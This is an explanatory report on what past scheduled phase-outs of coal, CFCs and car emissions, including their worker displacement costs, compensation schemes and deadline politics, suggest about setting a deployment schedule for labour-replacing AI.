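# What scheduled technology phase-outs teach about the timing of AI deployment

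## Scheduled phase-outs, the cost of losing a job, and how AI differs

A scheduled phase-out is a law or agreement that sets dates by which people must stop making, selling or using an existing technology. Governments have used phase-outs to end coal-fired electricity, to eliminate the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that were used in refrigerators and spray cans and damaged the ozone layer, and to take high-emission cars off the market. The dates are usually years away, which gives firms time to replace their equipment and workers time to retire, retrain or look for other work. Many phase-outs also provide money for the owners of plants that had years left to run, regions that depended on one industry, and displaced workers, meaning people who lose a job because the job or workplace disappears and not because of anything they did.

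If artificial intelligence that can do people's work spreads faster than workers can find other jobs, a government might want to slow it with a deployment schedule, a rule that sets when or how fast a new technology may enter use. How much the phase-outs can teach about such a rule depends on what they did for displaced workers and on whether delaying a new technology resembles retiring an old one.

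### The main cases

*Coal phase-out and just transitions* (Wong, Röser and Maxwell, 2022), written for two Chinese coal provinces, traces the German and British coal phase-outs. The table lists these with the other phase-outs discussed most often. Several of the dates changed after governments first announced them.

| Case | Decision and end date | Workers affected | Who received money |
|---|---|---|---|
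| German hard-coal mining | 2007 agreement to end subsidies; last mines closed in 2018 | About 37,000 at the main mining company in 2005 | Miners, chiefly through early retirement; the mining company |
| German coal power | 2020 law; 2038 at the latest | Power-station staff and lignite miners | Coal regions (up to €40 billion); plant owners; older workers |
| British coal power | 2015 pledge; 2024 | Power-station staff | No dedicated compensation scheme |
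| Alberta coal power | 2015 plan for 2030; coal burning ended in 2024 | Power-station staff and the miners who supplied them | Plant owners; workers, through a transition programme |
| CFCs | 1987 treaty, later tightened; 1996 in rich countries, 2010 in developing ones | Staff of CFC makers and of firms that used CFCs | Firms in developing countries, through a common fund |
| Vehicle emission rules (European Union) | 2023 law; only zero-emission new cars from 2035, as first adopted | Engine and parts workers | Car buyers, through separate subsidies |

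Job losses are easiest to count when a company and its product disappear together. A factory that stops using CFCs still makes refrigerators, and a carmaker still makes cars, so any figure for those rows depends on which later job losses one attributes to the rule.

German hard coal fits the definition only loosely. In 2007 Germany agreed to stop subsidising the mines, which could not compete with imported coal, and the end of the subsidy closed them. Godinho's *Ensuring a Just Transition*, a case study of three European countries, cites a German parliamentary estimate that puts the cost of the phase-out at €38 billion for 2006 to 2018. That is about €1 million for each of the 37,000 workers, although the sum covers far more than payments to miners.

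### Measuring what a displaced worker loses

Displacement cost is economists' term for what a displaced worker loses over time, compared with similar workers who kept their jobs. The comparison matters because the worker's pay would have changed anyway. Someone who earned £300 a week before a closure and earns £300 five years later has still lost ground if similar people now earn £350. Studies therefore match people who lost their jobs with people of the same age, occupation and earlier pay who kept theirs, and follow both groups for years. The loss in each year is the gap between the two groups' pay, as a share of earlier pay.

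Most estimates of the cost of losing a job come from mass layoffs, in which a firm lays off perhaps a third of its staff in a short time while the rest of its industry carries on. Rud, Simmons and colleagues collect several of these estimates in *Job displacement costs of phasing out coal*. In one well-known American study, workers' earnings fell by about a third in the first year and were still 13 to 15% down after six years. Another study put the total loss over twenty years at around 1.7 times a worker's former annual earnings.

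Such averages are a poor guide to what happens when an industry ends. After an ordinary layoff, a machinist can go to a rival firm that needs machinists. When every employer in a trade closes, no one is hiring for its skills, and all its workers are looking for jobs at once. In mining, they are often looking in the same remote district, where the mine was the main employer and the shops depended on its workers' wages. The end of an industry also forces people to change occupation, and workers who do that after a layoff fare worse than those who stay in the same occupation.

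It also takes away the natural comparison group, because the miners still at work are about to lose their jobs too. When Rud and colleagues compared dismissed miners with these miners, the long-run difference between the two groups was not significant. This doesn't mean the loss was small, because both groups had suffered it, a few years apart.

### British miners as a yardstick

Britain closed its mines without a plan for the miners. After the year-long strike of 1984–85, the government began to withdraw its support, and a third of the mines shut within two years. By 1994 only 26 were working, down from more than 200 at the start of the 1980s, and over 200,000 miners, about nine in ten, had lost their jobs. Retraining and regional programmes followed, with limited success. Godinho calls this an "unmanaged shock". The closures are the closest thing available to a measure of what happens when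 an industry ends and nobody has prepared for it.

Rud and colleagues used a British payroll survey that covers a random 1% of employees and follows each person by national insurance number, even when they change employers, move towns or spend time out of work. They studied people aged 25 to 55 who worked full time at a coal mine, had been with the same employer for at least two years running, and left mining for good between 1979 and 1995. Their sample had 2,152 displaced miners, each with a record from four years before the job loss to fifteen years after.

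For comparison, they matched each miner to a blue-collar manufacturing worker in the same broad occupation, using age, sex, county, hours, union-bargained pay and earlier earnings. In the year before the job loss, the miners averaged £355 a week and their counterparts £353, in 2000 prices. The comparison group included workers whether or not they stayed employed afterwards, because excluding those who lost their jobs would have exaggerated the miners' losses.

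The losses themselves come from a regression:

$$y_{ik} = a_i + \gamma_k + x_{ik}'\beta + \sum_{k=-3}^{15} \delta_k D_{ik} + u_{ik}$$

Here $y_{ik}$ is the pay of person $i$ in year $k$, counted from the job loss and divided by that person's earlier average. The term $a_i$ absorbs whatever is constant about the person, $\gamma_k$ whatever happened to everyone in that year, and $x_{ik}$ the effect of age, while $u_{ik}$ is the unexplained remainder. $D_{ik}$ marks the displaced miners in year $k$, so $\delta_k$ is the quantity of interest: how far their pay in that year stands from where the comparison group suggests it would have been. To get a single total, Rud and colleagues add up the fifteen yearly losses, discounting later ones at 5% a year:

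$$\sum_{k=1}^{15} \frac{\delta_k}{1.05^{\,k-1}}$$

How bad the result looks depends on how one treats miners who disappear from the payroll records, because some never worked again and others became self-employed, which the survey does not capture.

| Miners included | Loss in first year | Loss in year fifteen | Total loss, in years of former pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those in work in a given year | 40% | 20% | 3.9 |
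| Those with some earnings within four years | 80% | 10–20% | 4.0 |
| All, counting missing earnings as zero | 90% | 30% | 6.0 |

The bottom row, an upper bound, is about £100,000 per miner in 2000 prices. Even the top row, which covers a shorter period, is more than twice the American twenty-year figure. Older miners lost more than younger ones, and those who left around the time of the strike lost the most. The estimated losses were at least as large when the comparison group was metalworkers, who also had specialised skills and often worked in isolated places, or when the sample included only underground workers or only miners who left when a pit in their county closed.

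Even when every missing miner is counted as earning nothing, about two thirds of the total loss came from lower wages and a third from being out of work. A programme that only found each miner a new job would have left most of the loss in place.

Some of the old wage may have been pay for danger, or a premium won by a strong union, and Rud and colleagues cannot separate these from the value of a miner's skills. They estimate that people who moved into mining before 1984 gained only 5 to 10%, which suggests that the premium explains a modest part of a 40% fall. The measure also counts only earnings from employment, so it leaves out redundancy money, pensions and benefits. A German miner who left the pit at fifty on an early-retirement bridge, a payment that supports an older worker until the pension begins, would appear in this kind of data as a total loss, though he may have been quite comfortable.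 Displacement cost therefore shows how much income a compensation scheme has to replace, but not whether a scheme replaced it.

### What the evidence can support

No government has ever assigned phase-outs at random. The British study isolates the effect of losing a mining job fairly well, but it cannot isolate the effect of having no plan, because every miner in it lived through the same closure. Measuring that effect requires comparing Britain with countries that managed the decline, and those countries differed from Britain in many ways besides policy.

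The Ruhr, Germany's main hard-coal region, shows how hard the comparison is. Unemployment there stayed low through the 1960s even as the mines cut jobs quickly. Wong and colleagues credit social programmes and coal subsidies, but also a booming steel industry that hired former miners. When steel went into crisis in the 1970s, miners lost that alternative, and unemployment rose from under 2% in 1972 to around 10% in 1982. It then stayed between 10 and 16% for three decades. Most miners had reached retirement age by the final closure in 2018, so the gradual pace seems to have spared them a good deal of hardship, but it did much less for the people who would have become miners after them.

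*Lessons from previous 'Coal Transitions'* (Caldecott, Sartor and Spencer, 2017) reviews six national cases but acknowledges that there was often too little policy to evaluate, because economic shocks forced nearly all the closures and governments mostly reacted late. Only the Netherlands, which shut its mines between 1965 and 1975, did any real planning, and it had just found large reserves of natural gas. The paper also finds that short-term compensation was higher where unions were stronger, but that former miners and their regions did not necessarily end up better off in the long run.

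That last finding is a reason to be wary of treating the generous schemes as models to copy. They arose mostly in rich countries with strong unions, and workers there might have done better than British miners under almost any plan. The cases are good evidence that a government can carry out a long, paid wind-down and that an abrupt one can be ruinous, but weaker evidence of how much any single payment or programme achieved.

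### Holding back a technology that employers want

A phase-out removes a technology that its owners would have kept, whereas a deployment schedule for AI would make employers wait for a technology that they want and that replaces human labour.

The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because coal was often declining anyway. Godinho lists cheaper fuels, lost subsidies and foreign competition among the causes, along with mechanisation, which cut coal jobs even in places where output rose. In Britain, renewables and a carbon tax helped cut coal's share of electricity from over 60% in 1990 to 2% in 2020, so there was little left to close by the 2024 deadline. Economic pressure helped phase out coal on schedule, but it would work against a schedule for AI, because employers would gain more each year from breaking or dodging it as the systems become cheaper and more capable.

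AI would also change who benefits from delay. A mine owner and a miner both gain from a later closing date. In the Ruhr, as Wong and colleagues describe, coal companies with close ties to politicians and unions held up restructuring for about twenty years. Under an AI schedule, the worker would gain from delay and the employer would pay for it. Unions would have to win time against their employers' interests, without the help coal unions often got from mining companies.

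AI may also differ from past phase-outs in where displaced workers can go. When a coal plant closes to cut pollution, the job losses are a side effect, and whatever replaces the plant still needs people to build and run it. Companies buy labour-replacing AI in order to do without the worker. The miners of the 1960s could easily get jobs in steelworks because steelmakers could use coal from any source. A customer-service agent who loses a job to software will probably look first for other office work, where employers may be adopting the same software.

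The typical office worker, however, is better placed than a British miner was. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports Goldman Sachs research on Americans who lost jobs to technology over four decades. Over the following ten years, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as other displaced workers. Few of the jobs most exposed to AI are in towns with a single employer. The British figures are better read as a warning about how much workers can lose in an unplanned closure than as a forecast for accountants.

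### Job losses from AI in late 2026

So far the recorded losses are modest for an economy the size of the United States. US employers blamed AI for 142,393 announced job cuts from January through November 2026, 21% of the total, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). That was up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. Yet announced cuts of all kinds fell by 41% over the same period (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, roughly the number of British miners who lost their jobs between 1980 and 1994. This leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people quit (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Unemployment stood at 4.0% in November, though it fell that month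 because people left the labour force (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

The layoff counts rest on what employers choose to announce, and they may overstate or understate AI's role. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) quotes an economist at the labour-data firm Lightcast who sees no sign in the data of workers being replaced en masse. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) describes firms that cut staff before buying any AI, to free up money for it, so AI was the reason for those layoffs even though it had not done any of the workers' jobs. But Giella reports that when New York began asking employers in 2025 to disclose on their official layoff notices whether AI was involved, not one notice in the following year cited it. Either AI was not behind those layoffs or some employers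 prefer not to report it on a government form.

Early signs of displacement costs are nonetheless appearing. Goldman Sachs found that people who had lost jobs in AI-exposed work since 2025 took about a month longer to find a new one than other displaced workers, and were some 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The same article by Lichtenberg cites Stanford research on workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. Their employment is about 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed jobs, mainly because firms are hiring fewer of them. Layoff counts don't include people who were never hired. Nor are these people displaced workers in the sense used for miners, so severance pay or an early-retirement bridge would not reach them.

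## How the deadlines were set, tightened and postponed

A phase-out date helps workers only if it holds. An engineer who turns down another job because her power station has ten years left loses out if the government closes it in five, and a carmaker that expects the government to postpone the deadline has little reason to retrain anyone. Past deadlines have moved in both directions. Rich countries phased out CFCs four years before the deadline they had set in 1990, while American carmakers met the main limits of the 1970 Clean Air Act five or six years late. In December 2026, the European Union and Germany are reconsidering dates they set in 2023 and 2022 respectively.

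### A treaty that grew stricter

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, they agreed to reduce the use of CFCs, not to end it. Developed countries had to cut consumption to 20% below the 1986 level by 1994 and to 50% below it by 1998, according to the EPA, the US environmental regulator. They also had to freeze their use of halons, a related group of chemicals found in fire extinguishers. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) defines consumption as a country's production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys.

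$$C = \sum_i w_i\,(P_i + M_i - X_i)$$

Here $P_i$, $M_i$ and $X_i$ are the tonnes of chemical $i$ that the country produces, imports and exports, and $w_i$ is the chemical's weighting relative to a standard CFC. A cap on $C$ binds even a country that imports all its CFCs. It also lets each country choose which CFCs to cut first.

New measurements soon showed more damage to the ozone layer than scientists had expected. In London in 1990, the members agreed to end CFC use in developed countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996, according to the US atmospheric agency NOAA. The result was a step-down schedule, a series of dated limits that tighten until the final ban.

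| Agreement | CFCs still allowed in developed countries, as a share of the 1986 level |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from mid-1989; 80% from mid-1993; 50% from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995; 15% from 1997; none from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994; none from 1996 |

The phase-out date for methyl chloroform, an industrial solvent, moved up even further. The London meeting gave developed countries until 2005, according to *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*. SARDC's *Summary of Montreal Protocol Control Measures* lists the final deadline as the end of 1995.

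The treaty's procedures made the deadlines easier to tighten. It has a review clause, which lets members move the dates at set times or on set evidence, and from 1990 expert panels had to reassess the limits at least every four years. Members could then tighten the limit on a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds majority, though in practice they decided by consensus. The new limit bound every member without another round of ratification, so no single parliament could hold up an earlier date. Only adding new chemicals required each government to ratify an amendment.

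Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of these chemicals per person a year could comply ten years later than the rest. Under the London terms, their final date for CFCs was 2010. They had to freeze consumption in 1999, halve it by 2005 and cut it by 85% by 2007. The later dates had drawbacks. CFC output in China and India grew during the 1990s, and smugglers carried some of the world's remaining supply into the United States after the American ban took effect.

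Members could also exempt production for "essential" uses, meaning those that were necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and had no acceptable alternative. The main exemption was for asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to propel the drug. Members were still approving CFCs for inhalers more than a decade after 1996, while manufacturers developed and tested new versions. Companies had to apply through their governments for a fixed quantity in a given year, so the exemption did not reopen the market for refrigerators or spray cans.

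Members had to ban CFC imports from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. The import ban later covered products containing CFCs that were listed in an annex to the treaty, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* describes the purpose of these restrictions as stopping producers from moving to countries outside the treaty. The restrictions also gave countries that exported refrigerators a strong reason to join. A non-member could avoid them only by showing that it complied with the treaty's limits.

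Poorer countries also got money. The London meeting set up the Multilateral Fund, which the members made permanent in 1992, according to the encyclopedia entry *Montreal Protocol*. Rich countries pay into the fund, and it covers the "incremental cost" of switching, meaning what a factory has to spend only because of the treaty. For a refrigerator factory, that might be new filling equipment, a licence for a patented process and retraining for line staff. A committee of seven developed and seven developing countries approves the projects.

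Every country in the United Nations eventually joined. It is hard to tell how much of that was due to the trade ban and how much to the fund, because both were in place by the time most developing countries had to decide.

### Detroit's missed deadline

The US Congress was stricter with carmakers than the world's governments were with CFC makers, but less of what it required was done on time. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel than 1970 cars by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. No production car could yet do this. Congress chose the limits to protect public health and expected the deadlines to force engineers to find a way to meet them. A company faced a fine of up to $10,000, more than the price of most cars, for each car it sold that exceeded the limits.

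The only way to delay the deadline was a one-year suspension, which the EPA could grant if a company had tried in good faith to meet it, effective technology was not available, and a delay was in the public interest. The National Academy of Sciences was to provide independent evidence on the technology. Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and the truck maker International Harvester applied for suspensions, and sued after the EPA turned them down in May 1972.

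In February 1973, in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*, a federal appeals court in Washington sent back to the EPA its refusal to postpone the 1975 emission limits by a year. No car had yet run for 50,000 miles and stayed within those limits. The EPA had predicted that production cars would pass by adjusting readings from prototypes, using assumptions about fuel, catalysts and wear. The judges did not think the agency had shown that this method was reliable. They also thought that wrongly refusing the extra year could do more harm than wrongly granting it. A refusal might shut down a major carmaker and cause layoffs far beyond its own plants, while a delay would make the air only somewhat dirtier, because new cars are a small part of all the cars on the road and the EPA could set interim limits.

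The opinion also describes a problem that affects most technology deadlines, which is that each company has a reason not to get too far ahead of the others. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors because it had concentrated on the more promising type of catalyst. But the judges thought that if General Motors could not meet the limits, the government would almost certainly relax them for everyone, and Ford would have spent heavily on equipment the law no longer required.

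A deadline is weaker when firms expect each other to miss it. Suppose that getting ready costs a firm $1 billion, and that being unready would cost it $3 billion if the government enforced the date. Getting ready is worthwhile only if the firm thinks the chance of enforcement is above one in three. That chance depends on how many of its rivals get ready, because a government can punish one unready firm but is unlikely to shut down a whole industry. If firms expect each other to wait, each does better by waiting, and the government then has to relax the deadline, as they expected.

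In April 1973 the EPA granted the extra year. Congress postponed the limits again in 1974, during the oil crisis, and the EPA postponed them once more in 1975. In August 1977, when carmakers were about to start producing 1978 models that they could not legally sell, Congress wrote a new timetable. It moved the unburned fuel limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981. It also loosened the nitrogen oxide limit, so cars did not have to meet the original figure until the 1990s. The United Auto Workers, the industry's main union, had supported the companies' request for more time.

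The law still had much of its intended effect. The interim limits set in 1973 were strict enough that most 1975 models had catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases before they leave the car. Without a deadline, even one they expected to be postponed, carmakers would probably not have fitted them so soon.

### California's quota for electric cars

In 1990 California's air regulator required the seven largest carmakers to make zero-emission cars 2% of their sales in the state in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice that meant battery cars. General Motors had just shown a prototype, which encouraged the regulator to think the technology was close.

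The batteries did not improve fast enough. A panel of experts told the regulator in 1995 that advanced batteries would not be in commercial production by 1998, and in March 1996 the regulator dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002 but kept the 10% quota for 2003. In return, the carmakers agreed to put a limited number of advanced electric cars on the road and to sell cleaner petrol cars nationwide sooner than federal law required. Later revisions let them meet much of the remaining quota with very clean petrol cars and hybrids, and carmakers sued the regulator over the rest. Electric cars did not reach 10% of new sales in California until about 2021.

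The regulator had asked for evidence before it moved the dates, and it got something in return for the delay. But the 1996 decision removed every deadline for the next six years, so any supplier that had built a business around the 1998 quota lost its customers.

### The European rule for 2035

The EU's schedule for cars has changed most in the past year. Its 2023 law requires carmakers to cut the average emissions of new cars to 55% below 2021 levels by 2030 and to zero by 2035, which in effect ends the sale of new petrol and diesel cars. Carmakers pay a penalty for every gram their average is over the limit.

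In December 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed loosening the rule. The industry and several member states had been calling for this, according to DieselNet's *EU Commission releases Automotive Package proposals* (2025). The proposal would reduce the 2035 target to 90% and let carmakers offset the rest with credits, as Akin Gump's *Steering Toward 2035* (2025) explains. Credits for low-carbon steel could cover up to 7% and credits for renewable fuels up to 3%, according to the law firm CMS.

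The member states still could not agree. France and Germany blocked each other until October 2026, when they struck a deal. *France and Germany strike deal to further weaken EU combustion engine phaseout* (Amelang, 2026) summarises press reports that France would support Germany on cars in return for German support for French demands that public money favour goods made in the EU. The deal keeps the 90% target but drops the obligation to offset the other 10%. In early November the European Parliament's environment committee voted 48 to 30 for a slightly lower target of 87.5%. Euronews' *MEPs back further weakening of 2035 car emissions targets* (2026) calls the vote a U-turn.

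| Version | Cut in average new-car emissions by 2035 | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Law of 2023, still in force | 100% | No emissions allowed |
| Commission proposal, December 2025 | 90% | Carmakers must offset it with steel and fuel credits |
| Franco-German deal, October 2026 | 90% | No offset |
| Parliament committee, November 2026 | 87.5% | Steel credits available, but no duty to offset |

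None of this is law yet, but a full ban in 2035 now looks unlikely. The full Parliament was due to vote on its position in December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026). It must then reach agreement with the member states. Euronews' *EU moves to water down car emissions rules after Franco-German push* (2026) reports that new EU plans that surfaced on 7 December would also drop the offset.

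Politicians have kept the 2035 date in every one of these versions but changed what has to happen by then, so the date alone would mislead a worker at an engine plant. A 90% target would let a company sell roughly one conventional car for every nine electric ones, or a larger share of plug-in hybrids, and engine plants that were due to close could stay open indefinitely. The committee would also count cars that run only on approved renewable fuels as "zero-emission".

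### German coal: one country, two dates

Germany's 2020 coal law sets 2038 as the national end date for coal power. It limited capacity at the end of 2022 to 15 gigawatts for hard coal and 15 for lignite, a soft brown coal that power companies burn near the mine. By 2030 the limits fall to 8 and 9 gigawatts. The law also requires the government to review the phase-out in 2022, 2026, 2029 and 2032. The drafters mostly had a faster phase-out in mind, and at these reviews the government must consider, among other things, whether closures planned for the 2030s could come up to three years early.

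In 2022 Germany's federal government, the state of North Rhine-Westphalia and the power company RWE agreed that RWE would stop generating power from lignite in the Rhineland, the mining region west of Cologne, in March 2030, eight years ahead of the national deadline. The eastern lignite regions kept the 2038 date. The agreement also allows the federal government to put RWE's last three units, about 3 gigawatts, into a reserve until the end of 2033.

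Germany may now use that valve. It needs new gas-fired plants to cover the hours when there is little wind or sun, but it has repeatedly postponed the auctions for them. The first auction ended only in early November 2026, and the winning plants need not start until 2031, a year after the coal units are due to stop, according to Amelang's *NRW state premier casts doubt on 2030 coal exit in Rhineland* (2026). Andreas Löschel, who chairs the government's expert commission on the energy transition, says there could be problems in the winters of 2031 and 2032. North Rhine-Westphalia's premier no longer vouches for the 2030 date, and his government has ordered a new study, according to Rundschau Online's *NRW-Landesregierung gibt im Ringen um den Kohleausstieg 2030 neues Gutachten in Auftrag* (2026). Some energy experts want politicians to abandon the early exit, according to Breitkopf's *Kohleausstieg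 2030* (2026).

The review that should have settled this was due from the economy ministry by 15 August 2026, but the ministry postponed it to 2027, saying it wanted to take the gas auctions into account. Waiting for the auctions is reasonable, but power-station staff who were promised an answer in August still don't know whether their jobs will end in 2030 or 2033. *Germany may continue to run some coal plants* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, reports that the delay itself led traders to expect the plants to run longer.

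Both dates officially stand. RWE says it is keeping to 2030 if enough backup plants are built. It has already secured compensation for closing its lignite plants, which may partly explain why it is willing to keep to that date.

### Why some dates held

Having a working substitute seems to matter most in meeting a phase-out deadline. The California quota failed because the batteries weren't good enough, and the Rhineland date is in doubt because the gas plants are late. Britain met its 2024 deadline for ending coal power with substitutes already in place.

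CFCs only partly fit this pattern. Spray-can makers had alternatives, and the United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but in 1987 nobody was selling a good replacement for the CFCs in refrigerators. Chemical companies had candidates in the laboratory, but several had slowed their research in the early 1980s when the threat of regulation faded. Once the treaty guaranteed a market for substitutes, the main producers pooled their safety testing and built plants within a few years. So a substitute need not be on sale when a government sets the date, provided that the remaining work can be finished with money and a few more years. The catalytic converter was in much the same position in 1970, and it arrived nearly on time, although the full limits took effect late.

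The number of producers explains less. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, with DuPont alone making about a quarter, and a few factories are easier to inspect than many workshops. But there were only three big American carmakers in 1973, and that made the deadline harder to enforce, because closing even one of them would have caused a national crisis. DuPont could give up CFCs and remain a large, profitable company because they brought in only around 2% of its revenue, whereas Ford depended on selling cars.

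Trade penalties solved the CFC treaty's problem of leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to places the rule does not cover. They would do less for the European car rule, which already applies to every new car sold in the EU, so a carmaker cannot avoid it by moving abroad. The carmakers complain that Chinese companies make electric cars more cheaply. *Critics warn Franco-German EU car emissions deal would weaken domestic carmakers* (Clean Energy Wire, 2026) reports that Germany has cited this competition and American tariffs in arguing that its manufacturers need more time. Trade penalties might help enforce a schedule for AI, but European carmakers' experience suggests that they would not stop complaints from domestic firms that are losing to foreign rivals.

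Deadlines also differed in who organised against them. In Detroit the companies and the union opposed the date together and got what they wanted. In Europe the car industry has the backing of the German government. CFC producers also began as opponents, and an American trade group fought early proposals for a ban, but DuPont came out for international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. One reason was scientific, as a major review had linked CFCs to ozone loss. DuPont also stood to sell the replacements, which cost more, and a worldwide ban would keep rivals from undercutting it with the old product.

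Four or five cases cannot show how much each factor mattered, especially since the factors tend to occur together. A company with a good substitute has less reason to lobby against a deadline, and governments are more willing to threaten trade penalties when their own companies have a substitute. The science also differed between cases. Evidence of a hole in the ozone layer was getting worse while the negotiators met, but no comparable shock pushed legislators to hold American carmakers to their deadline.

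A deployment schedule for AI would be unusual because employers could not argue that the substitute wasn't ready. If a government delayed the use of AI in call centres, the people who already work there would keep doing the job. Employers could still attack the date on the same grounds as the European one, by pointing to competitors abroad that were not waiting. Like Ford in 1973, companies that had kept their staff and put off buying AI would risk losing out if the government gave way to those that had not.

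### When the same firm makes the replacement

The CFC ban appears to have displaced few workers. The usual explanation is that DuPont, the British company ICI and other producers switched from one family of refrigerants to another. Making the new chemicals took chemical engineers, process operators and maintenance crews, much as making the old ones had, and often the same company employed them. Some of the replacements were temporary. Developed countries phased out hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone less than CFCs do, in steps on a separate schedule from 1996 to 2020, so producers had another two decades to switch again.

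However, most people whose work involved CFCs used them rather than made them. They built refrigerators, blew foam for insulation or cleaned circuit boards. The ban changed an ingredient and some of their equipment, but they could continue the same work. That continuity probably protected more jobs than DuPont's new product line did, since many users switched to substitutes that CFC makers did not sell, such as hydrocarbons in spray cans or water-based cleaning in electronics.

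The argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on workers. CFC plants have no equivalent of Rud and colleagues' study of British miners. A company can keep its headcount steady while closing a plant in one state and opening a more automated one in another, but it may not hire the first plant's operators for the second. The treaty caused no visible wave of layoffs, which is good evidence that total job losses were small but little evidence of how workers on closed CFC lines fared.

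Cars are a harder test of the idea, because the substitute is a different machine. Volkswagen makes both petrol and electric cars, so an assembly worker who fits seats and doors can keep doing that job. A company that makes only fuel injectors, exhausts or gearboxes has no product to sell for an electric car. In a 2021 forecast for CLEPA, the European car-parts lobby, the consultancy PwC estimated that an all-electric market would make about 501,000 supplier jobs obsolete by 2040, about 70% of them between 2030 and 2035. PwC also projected 226,000 new jobs in electric powertrains, mostly in batteries, for a net loss of 275,000. CLEPA paid for the forecast and wanted a slower transition, so the totals should be treated with caution, but there is less reason to doubt that the gains and losses fall on different firms.

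Other research disputes that electric cars take less labour to build than petrol cars. Cotterman, Fuchs and colleagues collected data from manufacturers on each step of production and estimated that an electric powertrain takes more hours of work than a petrol one once the battery cells are included. If so, the number of jobs depends largely on where companies make the batteries, and a cell factory in China, or even in Hungary, would do little to help a gearbox machinist elsewhere in Europe.

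Employment figures do not settle the argument over jobs, because other pressures hit the industry at the same time. Car jobs in Detroit fell sharply in the mid-1970s and again after 1979, but both were periods of recession and expensive oil, and Japanese imports were also growing during the second. The current job losses in the German industry coincide with weak demand, American tariffs and Chinese competition. Supporters and opponents of the 2035 rule both claim to be defending jobs. The industry wants time to adjust, while critics of the Franco-German deal think that slowing down will leave European firms further behind. CMS sees some relief for carmakers in the new proposals but warns that later deadlines may slow the move to electric cars at some European brands while Chinese rivals press ahead. To decide between the two sides, researchers would have to follow individual engine and gearbox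 workers through the change and compare them with similar workers in other trades. There is little evidence of that kind so far.

A customer-service worker is more like the gearbox machinist than the refrigerator worker. The company that sells the AI system does not employ her, and it needs far fewer people to run the system than the system can replace. Her employer may stay in business and even grow, as the refrigerator makers did, without needing her. She would keep her job only if her employer gave her other tasks, and a deadline alone gives it no reason to create them.

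## Who negotiated the phase-outs and who was compensated

A phase-out deadline sets when jobs end, but not who pays for the loss. Germany put both questions to a single body in which the coal unions had votes. Its governing parties were divided over coal, so in June 2018 the government appointed the Commission on Growth, Structural Change and Employment, usually called the coal commission. The commission had about six months to propose an end date, a path to it and a plan for new jobs in the mining regions.

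### How the coal commission worked

According to Ngo Thuy (2024), in *Coal Phase-Out in Germany*, federal ministries drew up lists of candidates and negotiated over them until 31 people remained. Three were members of parliament, who could speak but not vote.

| Group | Votes | Main gains |
|---|---|---|
| Coal regions | 7 | Up to €40 billion over 20 years |
| Business and industry | 5 | Help with higher electricity prices |
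| Scientists | 5 | None of their own |
| Energy industry associations | 4 | Negotiated compensation; closures spread over almost two decades |
| Environmental groups | 3 | An end date, early closures, no new coal plants |
| Trade unions | 3 | No compulsory redundancies; protected incomes |
| Federal employment agency | 1 | None of its own |

RWE and LEAG, the companies that run most of Germany's lignite mines and plants, had no seats on the commission. The energy associations represented them, along with many smaller firms that had already invested in wind and gas. The lignite-mining states had no votes either, but they sent senior politicians to every meeting, and two of the four chairs were former state premiers. When the commission was close to finishing in November 2018, the premiers of these states went to Chancellor Angela Merkel and got the deadline extended.

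*Overcoming political stalemates* (2023), a study based on 18 interviews with members, concludes that the groups took part because none of them could get what it wanted any other way. Environmental groups could bring tens of thousands of people to a forest that RWE wanted to clear for a mine, but they couldn't close a power station. Even though the companies could keep their plants running, they had no way to plan around a phase-out date that changed with every election.

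The early sessions were mostly expert hearings and trips to the mining areas. The unions considered walking out because members' remarks kept reaching the press, sometimes during the meeting. Tasini (2025), in *Making Just Transition A Reality*, describes how the chairs then moved the hard bargaining into a small group with one person each from the union federation, the energy association, the municipal utilities, industry, the environmental groups and a research institute. Environmentalists had begun with a figure of about 25,000 workers who stood to lose, which is small for Germany. The unions had successfully argued that the plan had to cover whole districts, because every mining job supported two or three others.

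The German coal commission's last session, on 25 January 2019, was planned for five hours and took nearly twenty. The government had set no budget limit, and its finance ministry played little part in the talks. Earlier drafts had offered the coal regions €1 billion a year for 20 years. By the end of the night this had risen to €2 billion a year, an increase the full commission had never debated. Ronald Pofalla, one of the chairs, had been Merkel's chief of staff and could confirm that the government would support the total. The members then approved the report by 27 votes to 1, according to Coal Transitions' *The German Coal Commission*. Only Hannelore Wodtke, who represented people living near the mines of Lusatia, in eastern Germany, voted against it.

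Near-unanimity was easier to reach because most of the cost fell on taxpayers, and no member had the job of representing them. The think tank Agora Energiewende estimated the public cost of the recommendations at €69–93 billion over 20 years.

| Purpose | Estimated cost (€ billion) |
|---|---|
| Coal regions | 40 |
| Relief from higher electricity prices | 16–32 |
| Plant owners | 5–10 |
| Early retirement for workers | 5–7 |
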